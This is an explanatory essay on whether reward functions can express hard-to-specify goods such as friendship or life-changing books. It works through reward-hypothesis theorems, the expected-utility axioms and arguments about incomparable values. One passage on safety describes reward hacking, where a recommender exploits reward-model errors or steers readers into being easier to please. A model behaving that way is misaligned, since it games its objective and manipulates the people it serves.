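# Can reward functions capture human goods that are hard to specify?

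## What a reward function is, and four questions about it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number, and a reward function is the rule that assigns one to each thing the program experiences or does. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to train programs to play video games, control robots and choose advertisements. It has also been a standard part of training chatbots since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022.

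In each of these cases, somebody has to decide what earns reward. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward, but the right number is much less obvious for friendship, for understanding a subject, or for a book that changes someone's life. Hard-to-specify goods like these are things people value and can often recognise, but cannot state as a complete rule or measure. Researchers disagree about whether a reward function can capture such goods, partly because they treat several different questions as one.

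### States, actions and returns

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces the vocabulary with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, here the room's temperature. The *actions* are what the agent (the program that learns) can do, here turning the heater on or off. A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each state, such as "heater on below 70°F, off otherwise". The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise.

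The agent's task is to find a policy with a high *return*, which is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted. Over three steps with rewards r₀, r₁ and r₂:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the room warms from 66°F to 68°F to 70°F. The rewards are 0, 1 and 1, and the return is 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. If the room had started at 70°F, stayed in range for a second step and then cooled to 66°F, the rewards would have been 1, 1 and 0, and the return 1.9. Both sequences contain two comfortable steps, but the second has a higher return because the comfort comes earlier. If chance affects what happens (someone may open a window), the agent maximises the *expected* return, which is the average return over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

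The setup for chatbots is usually simpler. Lambert explains that the prompt is the state, the whole reply is one action, and a single reward for the reply replaces the sum of rewards.

### Two ways to supply a reward

As with the thermostat, people can write the reward by hand for some much harder tasks. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) gives the examples of mathematics, where a program can compare the final answer with the known one, and computer code, where a program can run a set of tests. Each check yields a 1 or a 0.

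When several things matter, a designer can measure each one and take a weighted sum. Suppose a book recommender earns one point when a reader finishes a book and half a point for every star in the reader's rating. A finished book rated three stars then earns 2.5 points, and so does an abandoned book rated five. The designer has decided, perhaps without noticing, that finishing a book is worth two stars. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, try to replace this kind of guesswork with a procedure. It leads a non-expert from a task described in ordinary words to its basic objectives, then to measurable outcomes, and finally sets the weights by asking the person for preferences.

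Preferences can also replace the formula altogether. A person who wants a simulated robot to do a backflip would struggle to define one in terms of positions and velocities, but can easily tell which of two attempts looks more like one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built a system that learns from such comparisons. People watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the better clip in each pair. A neural network, now called a *reward model*, learned to predict their choices. Meanwhile, the agent practised to raise the predicted reward, and its attempts supplied new clips to compare. The robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback.

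The step from choices to numbers uses a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards that the model assigns to two options, then:

probability that A is preferred to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the two rewards. With equal rewards it gives 0.5. With r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1 it gives 0.73, a prediction that A will win about 73 comparisons in 100. Training works backwards from people's answers, adjusting the rewards until the predicted probabilities fit them. Christiano and colleagues compare the resulting rewards to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points gives the chance that one beats the other.

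The predicted preference between two options depends only on the difference between their rewards. Rewards of 102 and 101 give the same probability, 0.73, as rewards of 2 and 1, so a reward model's score is meaningful only relative to other scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends testing such models on comparisons held back from training and on the behaviour they lead to, and advises against treating the raw score as an absolute quantity.

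The formula also relies on assumptions, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists: preferences are transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C), a single number underlies them, and it doesn't matter who is answering. The guide acknowledges that real judgements often break these assumptions. The people who compared clips for Christiano and colleagues could also answer that they could not compare the two, but the system left those answers out of its training data.

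### A recommender for books worth having read

A recommender could try to find books that a reader will be glad, years later, to have read. This idea comes from Joel Lehman, a machine-learning researcher who has looked for signs of such books in Goodreads reviews. In an interview with Filan (2025), he said that engagement and ratings are easy to quantify, but that the experiences people look back on with gratitude are harder to capture. In the vocabulary above, the state is whatever the system has on record about the reader, including the books read so far. An action is recommending a book, and the reward has not yet been specified.

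The system can record a click within seconds and, through an e-reader, whether the reader finished the book days or weeks later. It may also receive a star rating. These signals are plentiful and easy to collect, and each could serve as a *proxy reward*, which stands in for what people value because it is easier to write, measure or learn. But people also click on a book because of its cover, finish thrillers they soon forget, and give a novel five stars because a friend wrote it.

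What is good is hard to specify partly because it depends on context. *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content* (2025) includes one reader's two reviews of Donna Tartt's novel *The Goldfinch*. In January 2014 the reader loved it, and reflected that a book can arrive at exactly the right moment to teach a reader something, and might have had no effect at any other time. By September the same reader had reread it for a book club, had noticed the adverbs and clichés, and wanted to lower the rating to four and a half stars. It is not clear which review a reward function should reproduce.

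The problem extends beyond novels. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) points out that people can communicate only some of what they value, so a machine has to extrapolate to the rest. That would be fairly easy if human values came down to one principle, such as pleasure, but the paper argues that they do not and that most are highly contextual.

Readers who could not define a life-changing book can often name one. Murphy notes that judging something is generally easier than producing it, and learned rewards rely on this. But people must be able to make the judgement when they are asked. A person comparing two recommended titles sees only the covers and blurbs, and can't yet know how either book would affect them over the next ten years.

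People also disagree about what the good is. For example, a man may be glad he read a book that his family thinks made him hard to live with. In *Machine Love*, Lehman (2023) notes that psychology, philosophy and other fields have no agreed definition of human flourishing.

Rewards can also be delayed. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) studies a recommendation system with hundreds of millions of users, where the full reward can take several weeks to arrive. Waiting for it slows learning, but quicker signals reflect the long-term goal only imperfectly. The paper's method keeps updating a prediction of the final reward as early signals come in, and in a live test it did better than either waiting for the full reward or relying on the quick signals alone. *GenRec* (2026) describes a ranking system at Netflix. Because measures of long-term satisfaction are noisy and late, the system gives more weight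 in training to the kinds of viewing that past data link to good long-term outcomes.

Delays of weeks are manageable, on this evidence, but delays of years are harder, and discounting adds to the difficulty. If one step is a day and γ is 0.99, a reward five years away counts for about a hundred-millionth of its value. Setting γ to 0.9999 preserves about 83 per cent of that value, but the learning algorithm must then work out which of five years' recommendations led to the reward.

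### Four questions

Someone who doubts that a reward function can capture the value of such a book may have any of four doubts in mind.

Is the good *expressible*? It is if some reward function ranks behaviour exactly as the good does, whether or not anyone can find that function. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, argue that a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences it stands for, so the question is about those preferences. Suppose one policy would bring a reader twenty enjoyable detective novels, and another would bring her nineteen bad books and the one that sent her to medical school. We would need to know whether her later gladness ranks the two policies at all and, if it does, whether numbers attached to single steps can add up to that ranking. The reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward, is the claim that all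 goals can be well thought of in this way.

Is the good *specifiable*? This requires that people can write or learn a reward function that expresses it. If every reader, at seventy, gave each book a mark out of ten, and the good were simply the total of the marks, it would be expressible by stipulation. But a company that launches a recommender this year has only clicks, finished books and stars, because many of the marks won't exist for decades. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, call the description that would fully match the designers' wishes the *ideal specification*, and the objective that the designers actually build in the *design specification*. Their scheme starts from an ideal specification, so it assumes that the good is expressible.

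Is the reward *safe to maximise*? Suppose the company waits, collects the marks, and trains a reward model that predicts them well for books people picked up in the ordinary way. A policy that maximises the predicted marks will favour the titles with the highest predictions, some of which will be high because the model is wrong. Getting high reward without the result the designers intended is called reward hacking. Even without prediction errors, a recommender could raise the marks by steering readers towards books that make them easier to please. Lehman describes flourishing as hard to quantify and, separately, as hard to optimise without trouble.

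The last question is whether maximising the reward is *a good way to reach the good*. Suppose the marks are accurate and nothing in the catalogue can harm a reader. The recommender may still perform badly. Murphy describes the problem of sparse reward, where even a correct reward function gives zero for nearly everything the agent does, so the agent has very little to learn from. A reader may also need to read other books, perhaps dull ones with low marks, before the book that ends up mattering. An exact calculation of the best policy would include those earlier books, because the return counts later rewards, but a learning algorithm that has never reached the later reward gets no signal in their favour.

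A "no" to one of these questions does not settle the others. Perhaps no reward function can express gladness, because some readers cannot rank the lives that different books would have given them. Even then, a library could use star ratings to drop the worst tenth of its recommendations, and its readers might well be better off. Ratings are easy to collect, and using them this lightly is unlikely to hurt anyone.

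## Which goals a reward function can express

Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004. As Taha quotes it in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, the hypothesis is that we can think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as maximising the expected sum of a scalar (single-number) signal, the reward. So whatever a person cares about has to fit on one scale, add up over time and be averaged over possible outcomes.

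People often confuse the reward hypothesis, which is about whether rewards can represent every goal, with a later hypothesis about how intelligence arises. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence arises from maximising reward in a rich environment, and they note the difference between the two hypotheses themselves. One of their examples is an agent that earns +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect a great many, it might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, or build a company. They suggest that intelligence could emerge from almost any reward if the world is complex enough. An intelligent pebble collector would be evidence for their hypothesis, but it wouldn't show that a reward can represent a goal such as friendship.

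### Rewarding a single policy

The reward hypothesis is easy to satisfy if the goal is for an agent to follow one particular deterministic policy, which specifies exactly one action for each state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that a designer can give +1 whenever the agent takes the policy's action and −1 otherwise. An agent that always follows the policy then gets the highest possible return.

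This settles little, because people also care how bad the alternatives are. For example, the ideal recommender might suggest three particular books on three days. One real recommender differs only on the second day, when it suggests an equally good novel instead. Another differs only by suggesting, on that day, a guide to wild mushrooms that confuses the edible species with the deadly ones. Without discounting, both have a return of 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. The best policy still has the highest return, but a harmless mistake and a dangerous one lower it equally, so the reward doesn't rank behaviour by how good it is. That ranking matters because real agents rarely reach the best policy.

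The designer also has to know the right action in every state before writing the reward. Someone who knew which book would change each reader's life could hand out the books without needing a reward function.

### A goal that no Markov reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied whether rewards can express richer goals. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learner, Bob, who maximises whatever reward she gives him. Alice's task may be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). Either ranking may leave some pairs unranked. Alice has to use a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest state and action. Abel and colleagues proved that each kind of task includes some that no Markov reward can express.

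The proof needs only two states and two actions. Suppose a librarian fills a display table each week with either novels (action 1) or histories (action 2). The states are odd and even weeks, which alternate whatever she does. She wants variety, so she wants novels in one kind of week and histories in the other, in either order. If we write a policy as its odd-week action followed by its even-week action, then (1,2) and (2,1) are acceptable, and (1,1) and (2,2) are not.

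Starting from an odd week, the return of policy (a,b) is f(a) + g(b), where

f(a) = r(odd, a) × (1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …)

g(b) = r(even, b) × (γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + …)

To express the goal, the reward would have to make f(1) + g(2) and f(2) + g(1) both larger than f(1) + g(1) and f(2) + g(2). But the returns of the two acceptable policies add up to f(1) + f(2) + g(1) + g(2), and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. The totals couldn't be equal if both acceptable policies had larger returns than both unacceptable ones, so no choice of rewards and discount factor can express the librarian's goal.

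The reward function scores each week's choice separately, but the librarian cares about how the choices relate to each other. Abel and colleagues give another example, a robot on a grid that has to keep moving in one direction, no matter which. Many ordinary goods look similar. For example, pupils want a teacher to mark everyone by the same standard, and may care less about whether it is strict or lenient.

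Whether a reward function can express a goal also depends on how closely the reward has to match it. Suppose the librarian objects only to showing histories every week, and is equally happy with the other three policies. If we ignore discounting, one point for each week of novels gives (1,1) two points a fortnight, (1,2) and (2,1) one point each, and (2,2) nothing. Every acceptable policy earns more than the unacceptable one. However, an agent that maximises this reward will show novels every week, which the librarian never asked for. No Markov reward can give the three acceptable policies equal returns and the fourth a lower one. If the three have equal returns, then f(1) = f(2) and g(1) = g(2), so the fourth has the same return too.

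For small problems, Abel and colleagues can determine whether a suitable reward function exists. A policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, in which the weights reflect how often and how soon the policy leads to each state and action. Requiring one policy to beat another therefore gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming, a standard technique for solving such inequalities, either finds rewards that satisfy them all or shows that none exist. Abel and colleagues tested random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting some sets were inexpressible, and the number rose when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. The experiment shows that failures also occur outside specially built examples, but random sets of policies aren't human goals, so it doesn't measure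 what share of the things people value would fail.

Alice also has to know which environment Bob will act in, because a task may be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward function expresses it in all of them.

### Letting the reward depend on the past

The librarian's problem disappears if the reward can depend on the previous action. She can give a reward of 1 whenever this week's display differs from last week's and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, both acceptable policies then have a return of 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9, and both unacceptable policies have a return of 0. She could get the same effect by adding last week's display to the description of the state. The reward would then be Markov, since everything it depends on would be part of the current state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest this kind of repair for goals that depend on the past.

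So the impossibility result applies to a goal under a particular description of the world, and the same goal may be expressible under a richer one. But including more of the past in the description makes learning harder. Thirty weekly choices between a novel and a history book can form more than a billion sequences, and a learner that treated each sequence as a separate state would almost never see the same one twice. Abel and colleagues give this difficulty as one reason for concentrating on Markov rewards. In practice, a designer has to guess which parts of the past matter. For the librarian, only one item matters, but for a reader whose life a book may change, almost anything she has read or lived through could matter.

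A longer memory doesn't help with another of their counterexamples, in which two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. Since the two policies produce the same experiences, they have the same return under any reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, don't regard this as a real loss, because they assume that policies with the same results are equally good. That assumption seems right for a thermostat but is less obvious for friendship. Suppose two friends treat you equally well for forty years, but one would have left if you had fallen seriously ill, which you never did. Many people would rather have had the other friend, and a reward for what actually happened can't reflect that preference.

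Some practical tasks also depend on what could happen. For example, a robot might have to keep a route home open even if it never goes home. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, call such tasks modal and found that scalar Markov rewards can't express most of them.

### Four axioms and a reward with full memory

Bowling and colleagues asked exactly which goals a reward function can express. They start with a person's preferences over histories, meaning finite sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries that yield different histories with known probabilities. They then state conditions on those preferences, four of which are the axioms of the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. Below, A, B and C are lotteries, and pA + (1−p)C means getting A with probability p and C otherwise.

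- *Completeness*: for any A and B, the person prefers A, prefers B, or is indifferent. Indifference is a definite verdict, and having no view at all breaks the axiom.
- *Transitivity*: a person who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- *Independence*: a person who likes A at least as much as B also likes pA + (1−p)C at least as much as pB + (1−p)C, and the other way round, for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1.
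- *Continuity*: if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, there is some probability p at which the person is indifferent between B and pA + (1−p)C.

Philosophers have attacked completeness and continuity in particular, on grounds that belong with the question of whether all values fit on one scale.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences meet these conditions exactly when there is a utility function u whose expected value ranks every lottery as the person does. The utilities come from the break-even probabilities. We can give a dull book a utility of 0 and a life-changing book a utility of 1. If a reader is indifferent between a good thriller for certain and a 20 per cent chance of the life-changing book (with the dull one otherwise), the thriller has a utility of 0.2. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the zero and the size of a degree on a temperature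 scale, but once they are fixed, her preferences determine every other utility.

These axioms already guarantee a reward of a sort. Write h for the history so far, t for the next step, and h·t for the history with that step added. Then define

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

The reward for a step is the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. Suppose a reader's history has utility 0 at the start, 0.1 after one detective novel, 0.15 after another, and 0.9 after a book that leads her to medical school. The rewards are 0.1, 0.05 and 0.75, which add up to 0.9, the utility of the complete history. For any history, the intermediate utilities cancel in this sum, so every preference that satisfies the four axioms has a matching reward.

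This strong positive result answers part of the doubt about life-changing books. If a reader's later gladness gives a consistent ranking of all histories and lotteries, then some reward function expresses it, however long the delay and however much depends on context. But the reward needs a complete memory of the past, and nobody can calculate it without already having u.

### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues therefore looked for the extra condition that makes a Markov reward possible. They call it *temporal γ-indifference*. Let t·A mean that step t happens first and lottery A follows. For every step t there has to be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B, the person is indifferent between

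[1/(1+γ(t))] (t·A) + [γ(t)/(1+γ(t))] B

and

[1/(1+γ(t))] (t·B) + [γ(t)/(1+γ(t))] A

When γ(t) = 1, both lotteries are fair coin tosses. In the first, heads brings t and then A, and tails brings B. In the second, heads brings t and then B, and tails brings A. Both give the person the same chances of t, A and B, and the axiom requires that she not care which future follows t. More generally, the axiom requires that putting t in front of two futures multiplies the difference in utility between them by γ(t).

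With this axiom added, the theorem takes a few lines. Let A be any history h, let B be the empty history, and set the utility of the empty history to 0. The two lotteries above must have equal expected utility, so after multiplying both sides by 1 + γ(t) we have

u(t·h) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h)

If we call u(t) the reward r(t), this becomes

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

The utility of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest. Applying this rule repeatedly gives the familiar discounted sum, except that each step can have its own discount. A Markov reward of this form can represent a preference if and only if the preference satisfies all five axioms. The discount factor comes from the person's preferences, whereas in ordinary practice a designer picks it.

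The librarian's goal breaks the fifth axiom. After an odd week of novels, she prefers an even week of histories to one of novels, but after an odd week of histories, she prefers the reverse. Multiplying a difference by a number between 0 and 1 can shrink or remove it, but can't reverse it.

Learning produces the same kind of conflict. Suppose a reader with no Greek gets 1 unit of utility from a week with Homer in the original and 3 from a week with a thriller. A course in Greek grammar followed by the week with Homer is worth 10 to her, and the course followed by the thriller is worth 3. If r is the reward for the course, we need r + γ = 10 and r + 3γ = 3, which gives γ = −3.5. A better description again resolves the conflict. If the record of the Homer week includes whether she understood the text, reading it with and without understanding are different experiences, and each can have its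 own reward.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh studied a closely related series of conditions. The weakest, memorylessness, means that the past never changes how a person ranks possible futures. It allows a multiplier above 1, so one experience can make everything after it count for more, as learning to read might.

| Condition added to the four axioms | Form that the utility takes |
|---|---|
| None | Any u; the reward may need the whole history |
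| Memorylessness: the past never changes the ranking of futures | u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t)u(h), with m(t) any positive number |
| Temporal γ-indifference | u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), with γ(t) between 0 and 1 |
| Additivity: the past never changes how much better one future is than another | u(t·h) = r(t) + u(h) |
| Path-obliviousness: only the first and last states matter | u = φ(last state) − φ(first state) |

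In chess only the final position counts, while in gymnastics and figure skating the manner of getting there counts too. Friendship is surely more like skating. An additive reward can account for the manner as long as each moment has its own worth, but it has difficulty when a moment's worth depends on the moments around it.

### Testing independence

The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known challenge to independence in 1953. In a common version, a person first chooses between two options:

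- 1A: $1 million for certain
- 1B: an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing

Then the person chooses between two more:

- 2A: an 11 per cent chance of $1 million, and otherwise nothing
- 2B: a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, and otherwise nothing

Many people choose 1A and 2B. Suppose winning nothing has a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of x. Choosing 1A means 1 is greater than 0.89 + 0.10x, so 0.10x is less than 0.11. Choosing 2B means 0.10x is greater than 0.11, so no value of x fits both choices. The two pairs differ only in what happens in 89 cases out of 100, where both options of the first pair pay $1 million and both options of the second pay nothing. According to independence, this shared part shouldn't affect the choice.

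Reward functions can represent caution. If x is 1.3, each extra million is worth much less than the first, and a person with that utility function will turn down many gambles that would make money on average. This is ordinary risk aversion, and it is consistent with all four axioms. The axioms do exclude giving an outcome extra weight just because it is certain.

Defenders of independence can answer that people who choose 1A and 2B have made a mistake. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh explain the axiom by imagining that someone has already tossed the coin that decides whether the shared part applies. If the shared part applies, the choice makes no difference, and if it doesn't, the person should pick whichever option is better in the remaining cases. Bowling and colleagues distinguish people's goals from how they pursue them. Their theorem covers goals that a person can express rationally, regardless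 of the psychological evidence about how people actually choose.

The other possible answer is to redescribe the outcomes. Walking away with nothing after refusing a certain million is a different experience from losing a long shot, and may be much worse. If x is 1.3 and this kind of disappointment has a utility below −2, then 1A beats 1B and 2B still beats 2A, so the conflict is gone. But the reward now has to depend on the offers the person turned down as well as what she received. And if any awkward preference justifies a new description of the outcomes, the axioms no longer exclude anything. A redescription is convincing only when we can say independently why the difference matters, and for disappointment we probably can.

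### One number or several

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) object to representing reward as a single number in *Scalar reward is not enough*. They point out that animals have separate drives such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain, and that a self-driving car has to balance travel time, energy use and harm to people. They would give an agent a vector of rewards, one for each objective, and let it weigh the objectives against each other explicitly.

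Silver and colleagues noted that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that fixed weights miss some good compromises. Suppose three reading programmes score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for enjoyment and understanding. With weights w and 1 − w, the balanced programme always scores 4, while the better of the other two scores at least 5. So no choice of weights selects the balanced programme, though many readers might prefer it.

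This is a good argument against fixed weights, but a weaker one against scalars. The designer could wait until the end of the programme and use the lower of the two totals as a single reward, which gives 0, 0 and 4. This reward is Markov once the state includes a running record of both totals. More generally, an agent with a vector of rewards has to choose somehow, and if its choices satisfy the four axioms, there is a scalar that reproduces them.

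Some ways of choosing break the axioms, such as maximising a reward while keeping the average of something else within a limit. Suppose a library wants as much enjoyment as possible without overspending on average. Plan A yields 1 unit of enjoyment and balances the budget. Plan B yields 2 and overspends by 1. Plan C yields no enjoyment and saves 2. The library prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. But if each is mixed with an even chance of C, the A mixture yields 0.5 on average and the B mixture yields 1. Both mixtures stay within the budget on average, so the library prefers the B mixture. Independence rules out this reversal. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with constraints can fall outside their theorem. Lexicographic rules, under which no amount of one good makes up for any loss of another, conflict with continuity.

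Using several rewards can also make up for a poor description of the state. In the librarian's case, one reward could count weeks of novels and another weeks of histories, and a policy would be acceptable if it scored above zero on both. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, some list of Markov rewards can pick out that set. Skalse and Abate similarly show that a single Markov reward can't express most problems with several objectives.

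Vamplew and colleagues also make a practical argument that doesn't depend on these proofs. An agent that learns about enjoyment and understanding separately can adjust quickly when a reader's priorities change, and can report which one it sacrificed. An agent that has only received the combined score has to learn again from new rewards. These are reasons to keep separate scores even when a single number would express the goal.

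### Reward as notation

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan argue in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that anyone who writes down a Markov reward is committed to the five axioms, and so should ask whether the goal fits them. Abel and Ho (September 2026) compare rewards to the words and grammar of a sentence, and the preference they represent to its meaning. Two reward functions with very different numbers mean the same thing if they rank behaviour in the same way.

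They illustrate this with a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours. To stay motivated, she also rewards herself each day she runs faster than the day before. On its own, this extra reward changes her goal, because she can keep collecting it forever by repeatedly slowing down and speeding up. If she also subtracts a matching amount whenever she gets slower, the gains and losses cancel, and her best plan is the same as it was without the extra reward.

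Abel and Ho list several other notations for expressing goals that Markov reward cannot, including constraints, lexicographic orderings and temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "eventually" and "always". Markov reward has a computational advantage, since an algorithm can calculate a state's value from the values of the states that follow it. A designer may reasonably accept a slightly wrong goal if the notation makes good policies easy to find.

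Preferences may not capture everything we mean by a goal either. Abel and Ho suspect that any account of goals connected with experience can ultimately be expressed as some kind of preference. But *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* describes preferences as one language for goals, probably among others. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the five-axiom theorem on its own terms but argues that open-ended evolution is goal-directed in a way that the reward hypothesis was not designed to capture.

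All the theorems take the preference (or the set of acceptable policies) as given. They don't cover where it comes from, whether it is wise, or what to do if it changes. Bowling and colleagues provide an efficient algorithm that turns preferences satisfying the five axioms into rewards and discounts. It sorts short histories from worst to best and then finds break-even probabilities between them. With a thousand books and ten kinds of reader, that would take a few hundred thousand comparisons, which a computer can easily handle if somebody can supply the answers. But the reader in the earlier example can't say what chance of the book that will send her to medical school would be worth twenty good detective novels, because she doesn't know that she wants to be a doctor until she has read it.

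## Values that cannot be ranked on one scale

A reader may be unable to compare twenty good detective novels with the book that will send her to medical school, partly because she doesn't know the future. Even if she could see in full the life each choice would lead to, she might find neither better and still not think them equally good. Her preferences would then violate the completeness axiom, and the theorems that rely on it would no longer guarantee that a reward function can express those preferences.

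Isaiah Berlin gave the best-known account of why values might be impossible to rank on one scale. In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, he argued that people have many ultimate ends, that these ends often conflict, and that no single standard exists for settling the conflicts. A society may reasonably give up some liberty for more equality, but it still suffers a real loss, because equality isn't a kind of liberty. Berlin called this view pluralism and distinguished it from relativism, because he thought that such ends are objectively valuable and that people from other cultures can understand why.

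A reward function can handle conflicting values, as when a thermostat's designer gives weights to comfort and fuel costs. The difficulty comes from Berlin's further claim that there is no common standard for ranking values.

Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, applies a similar view to machines in *How to prevent AI from taking over the world* (2021). She argues that even someone who knew human values completely might be unable to program them. In her view, the pleasure of playing with a puppy and the joy of holding a newborn child can't be measured in the same units. She also holds that two options can be unequal without either being better, and that people partly create their values by choosing. These claims have different consequences for reward functions.

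### Four relations and two axioms

| Term | Meaning | Axiom it threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Incommensurable | No common unit measures both values | None directly |
| Incomparable | No comparison holds between the options | Completeness |
| On a par | The options are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal | Completeness |
| Lexical priority | No amount of one value outweighs any amount of another | Continuity |

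Philosophers don't all use these words the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, for example, calls two options incommensurable whenever neither is better and they are not equally good, which covers the second and third rows.

Things that are incommensurable in the sense of the first row can be easy to rank. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, points out that no unit measures both a slice of apple pie and a lifetime's achievement, yet the achievement is clearly better. A reward function can give the achievement a higher number without implying that it is worth some number of slices. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derive utilities from break-even probabilities, so the utilities don't need a natural unit.

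However, completeness covers gambles as well as certain outcomes. Someone who ranks the achievement above the pie, and the pie above nothing, must also consider some chance of the achievement exactly as good as getting the pie for certain. Without a unit for comparing the two, she may have no view across a range of probabilities, and her preferences are then incomplete even if she can rank every certain outcome.

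Lexical priority, by contrast, leaves nothing unranked. Suppose honesty has lexical priority over fun in a friend. Friend A is honest and dull, B is dishonest and fun, and C is dishonest and dull, so A is better than B and B is better than C. Continuity requires a probability p at which B is exactly as good as a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. No such probability exists, because any p above zero gives some chance of honesty, which outweighs any amount of fun, and a p of zero gives C, which is worse than B. A designer can approximate this priority by giving honesty a reward of 1,000 and fun a reward of 1. These rewards misrank B and the gamble only when the chance of honesty is below one in a thousand.

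A reward function can represent some claims that sound lexical. The philosopher James Griffin described a weaker relation, in which *enough* of one value outranks any amount of another, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is compatible with exact measurement. For example, if a thriller earns a reward of 1 every day forever and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the return is 10. A friendship worth 11 today therefore outweighs any number of daily thrillers without violating any axiom.

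### The small-improvement argument

Completeness is harder to defend. The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a person who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. We can add a pay rise of £500 a year to the legal job and set out the argument in steps:

1. Law is neither better nor worse than music as a career for this person.
2. Law with the rise is better than law without it.
3. Law with the rise is not better than music.
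4. If law and music were equally good, anything better than law would also be better than music. By step 2, law with the rise would then be better than music, which step 3 denies. So they are not equally good.
5. Law is therefore neither better than music, nor worse, nor equally good.

No assignment of numbers fits these judgements. By step 1, neither career can have the higher number, so their numbers are equal. By step 2, the rise increases law's number, which puts it above music's and contradicts step 3.

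Step 3 is the controversial one. It seems right to many people because £500 is too little to settle what kind of life to lead, and Chang cites experimental evidence that people do make such judgements. A defender of completeness has to say that for anyone truly balanced between the two careers, £500, or even a penny, should decide the choice.

The argument doesn't show whether the two careers are incomparable or on a par. Chang has a further argument for parity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. Mozart and Michelangelo were creative in such different ways that neither seems more creative than the other, nor do they seem exactly equal. Chang considers a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to someone plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor. If a small difference in creativity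 can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, he is also comparable with the sculptor before that, and so on back to Michelangelo.

This reasoning resembles the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough grains does. This resemblance makes it weaker than the argument about careers. The difference between parity and incomparability hardly matters for a reward function, which can represent neither because two numbers can only be equal or unequal.

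### Ignorance and vagueness

The careers may instead have a ranking that the person doesn't know. This is often plausible, since nobody has lived both lives. A correct reward function may then exist but still need to be found. In the meantime, a machine can assign probabilities to the candidate reward functions and maximise expected reward. If the probabilities are exact, this gives the machine a complete ranking to choose by. So if its estimates for law and music are exactly equal, the £500 makes it choose law, however uncertain it is.

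Chang replies with a case in which nothing relevant seems to be unknown. A person tastes apple pie and lemon sorbet and judges that neither is tastier. Whipped cream definitely improves the pie, but she still doesn't find it tastier than the sorbet. If the improvement might be too small for her to notice reliably, we can add more cream. If people are reliable judges of their own tastes, this is good evidence that full information doesn't always produce a ranking. It doesn't show how many choices between careers are like this.

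The philosopher John Broome explains these cases by vagueness. Some people are borderline bald, and counting their hairs doesn't settle whether they are bald. "Better career" may likewise have several acceptable precise meanings, some of which give slightly more weight to money and others to fulfilment. Each meaning gives a definite ranking of law and music, but where the rankings differ, it is indeterminate which career is better. The rise puts law ahead on some of these meanings and not on others, so step 3 is neither true nor false.

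If Broome is right, no reward function is uniquely correct, but there are many that aren't definitely wrong. A designer who picks one of these is like a legislature that sets the age of adulthood at 18. The legislature had to choose some age, and a slightly different one would have been as good.

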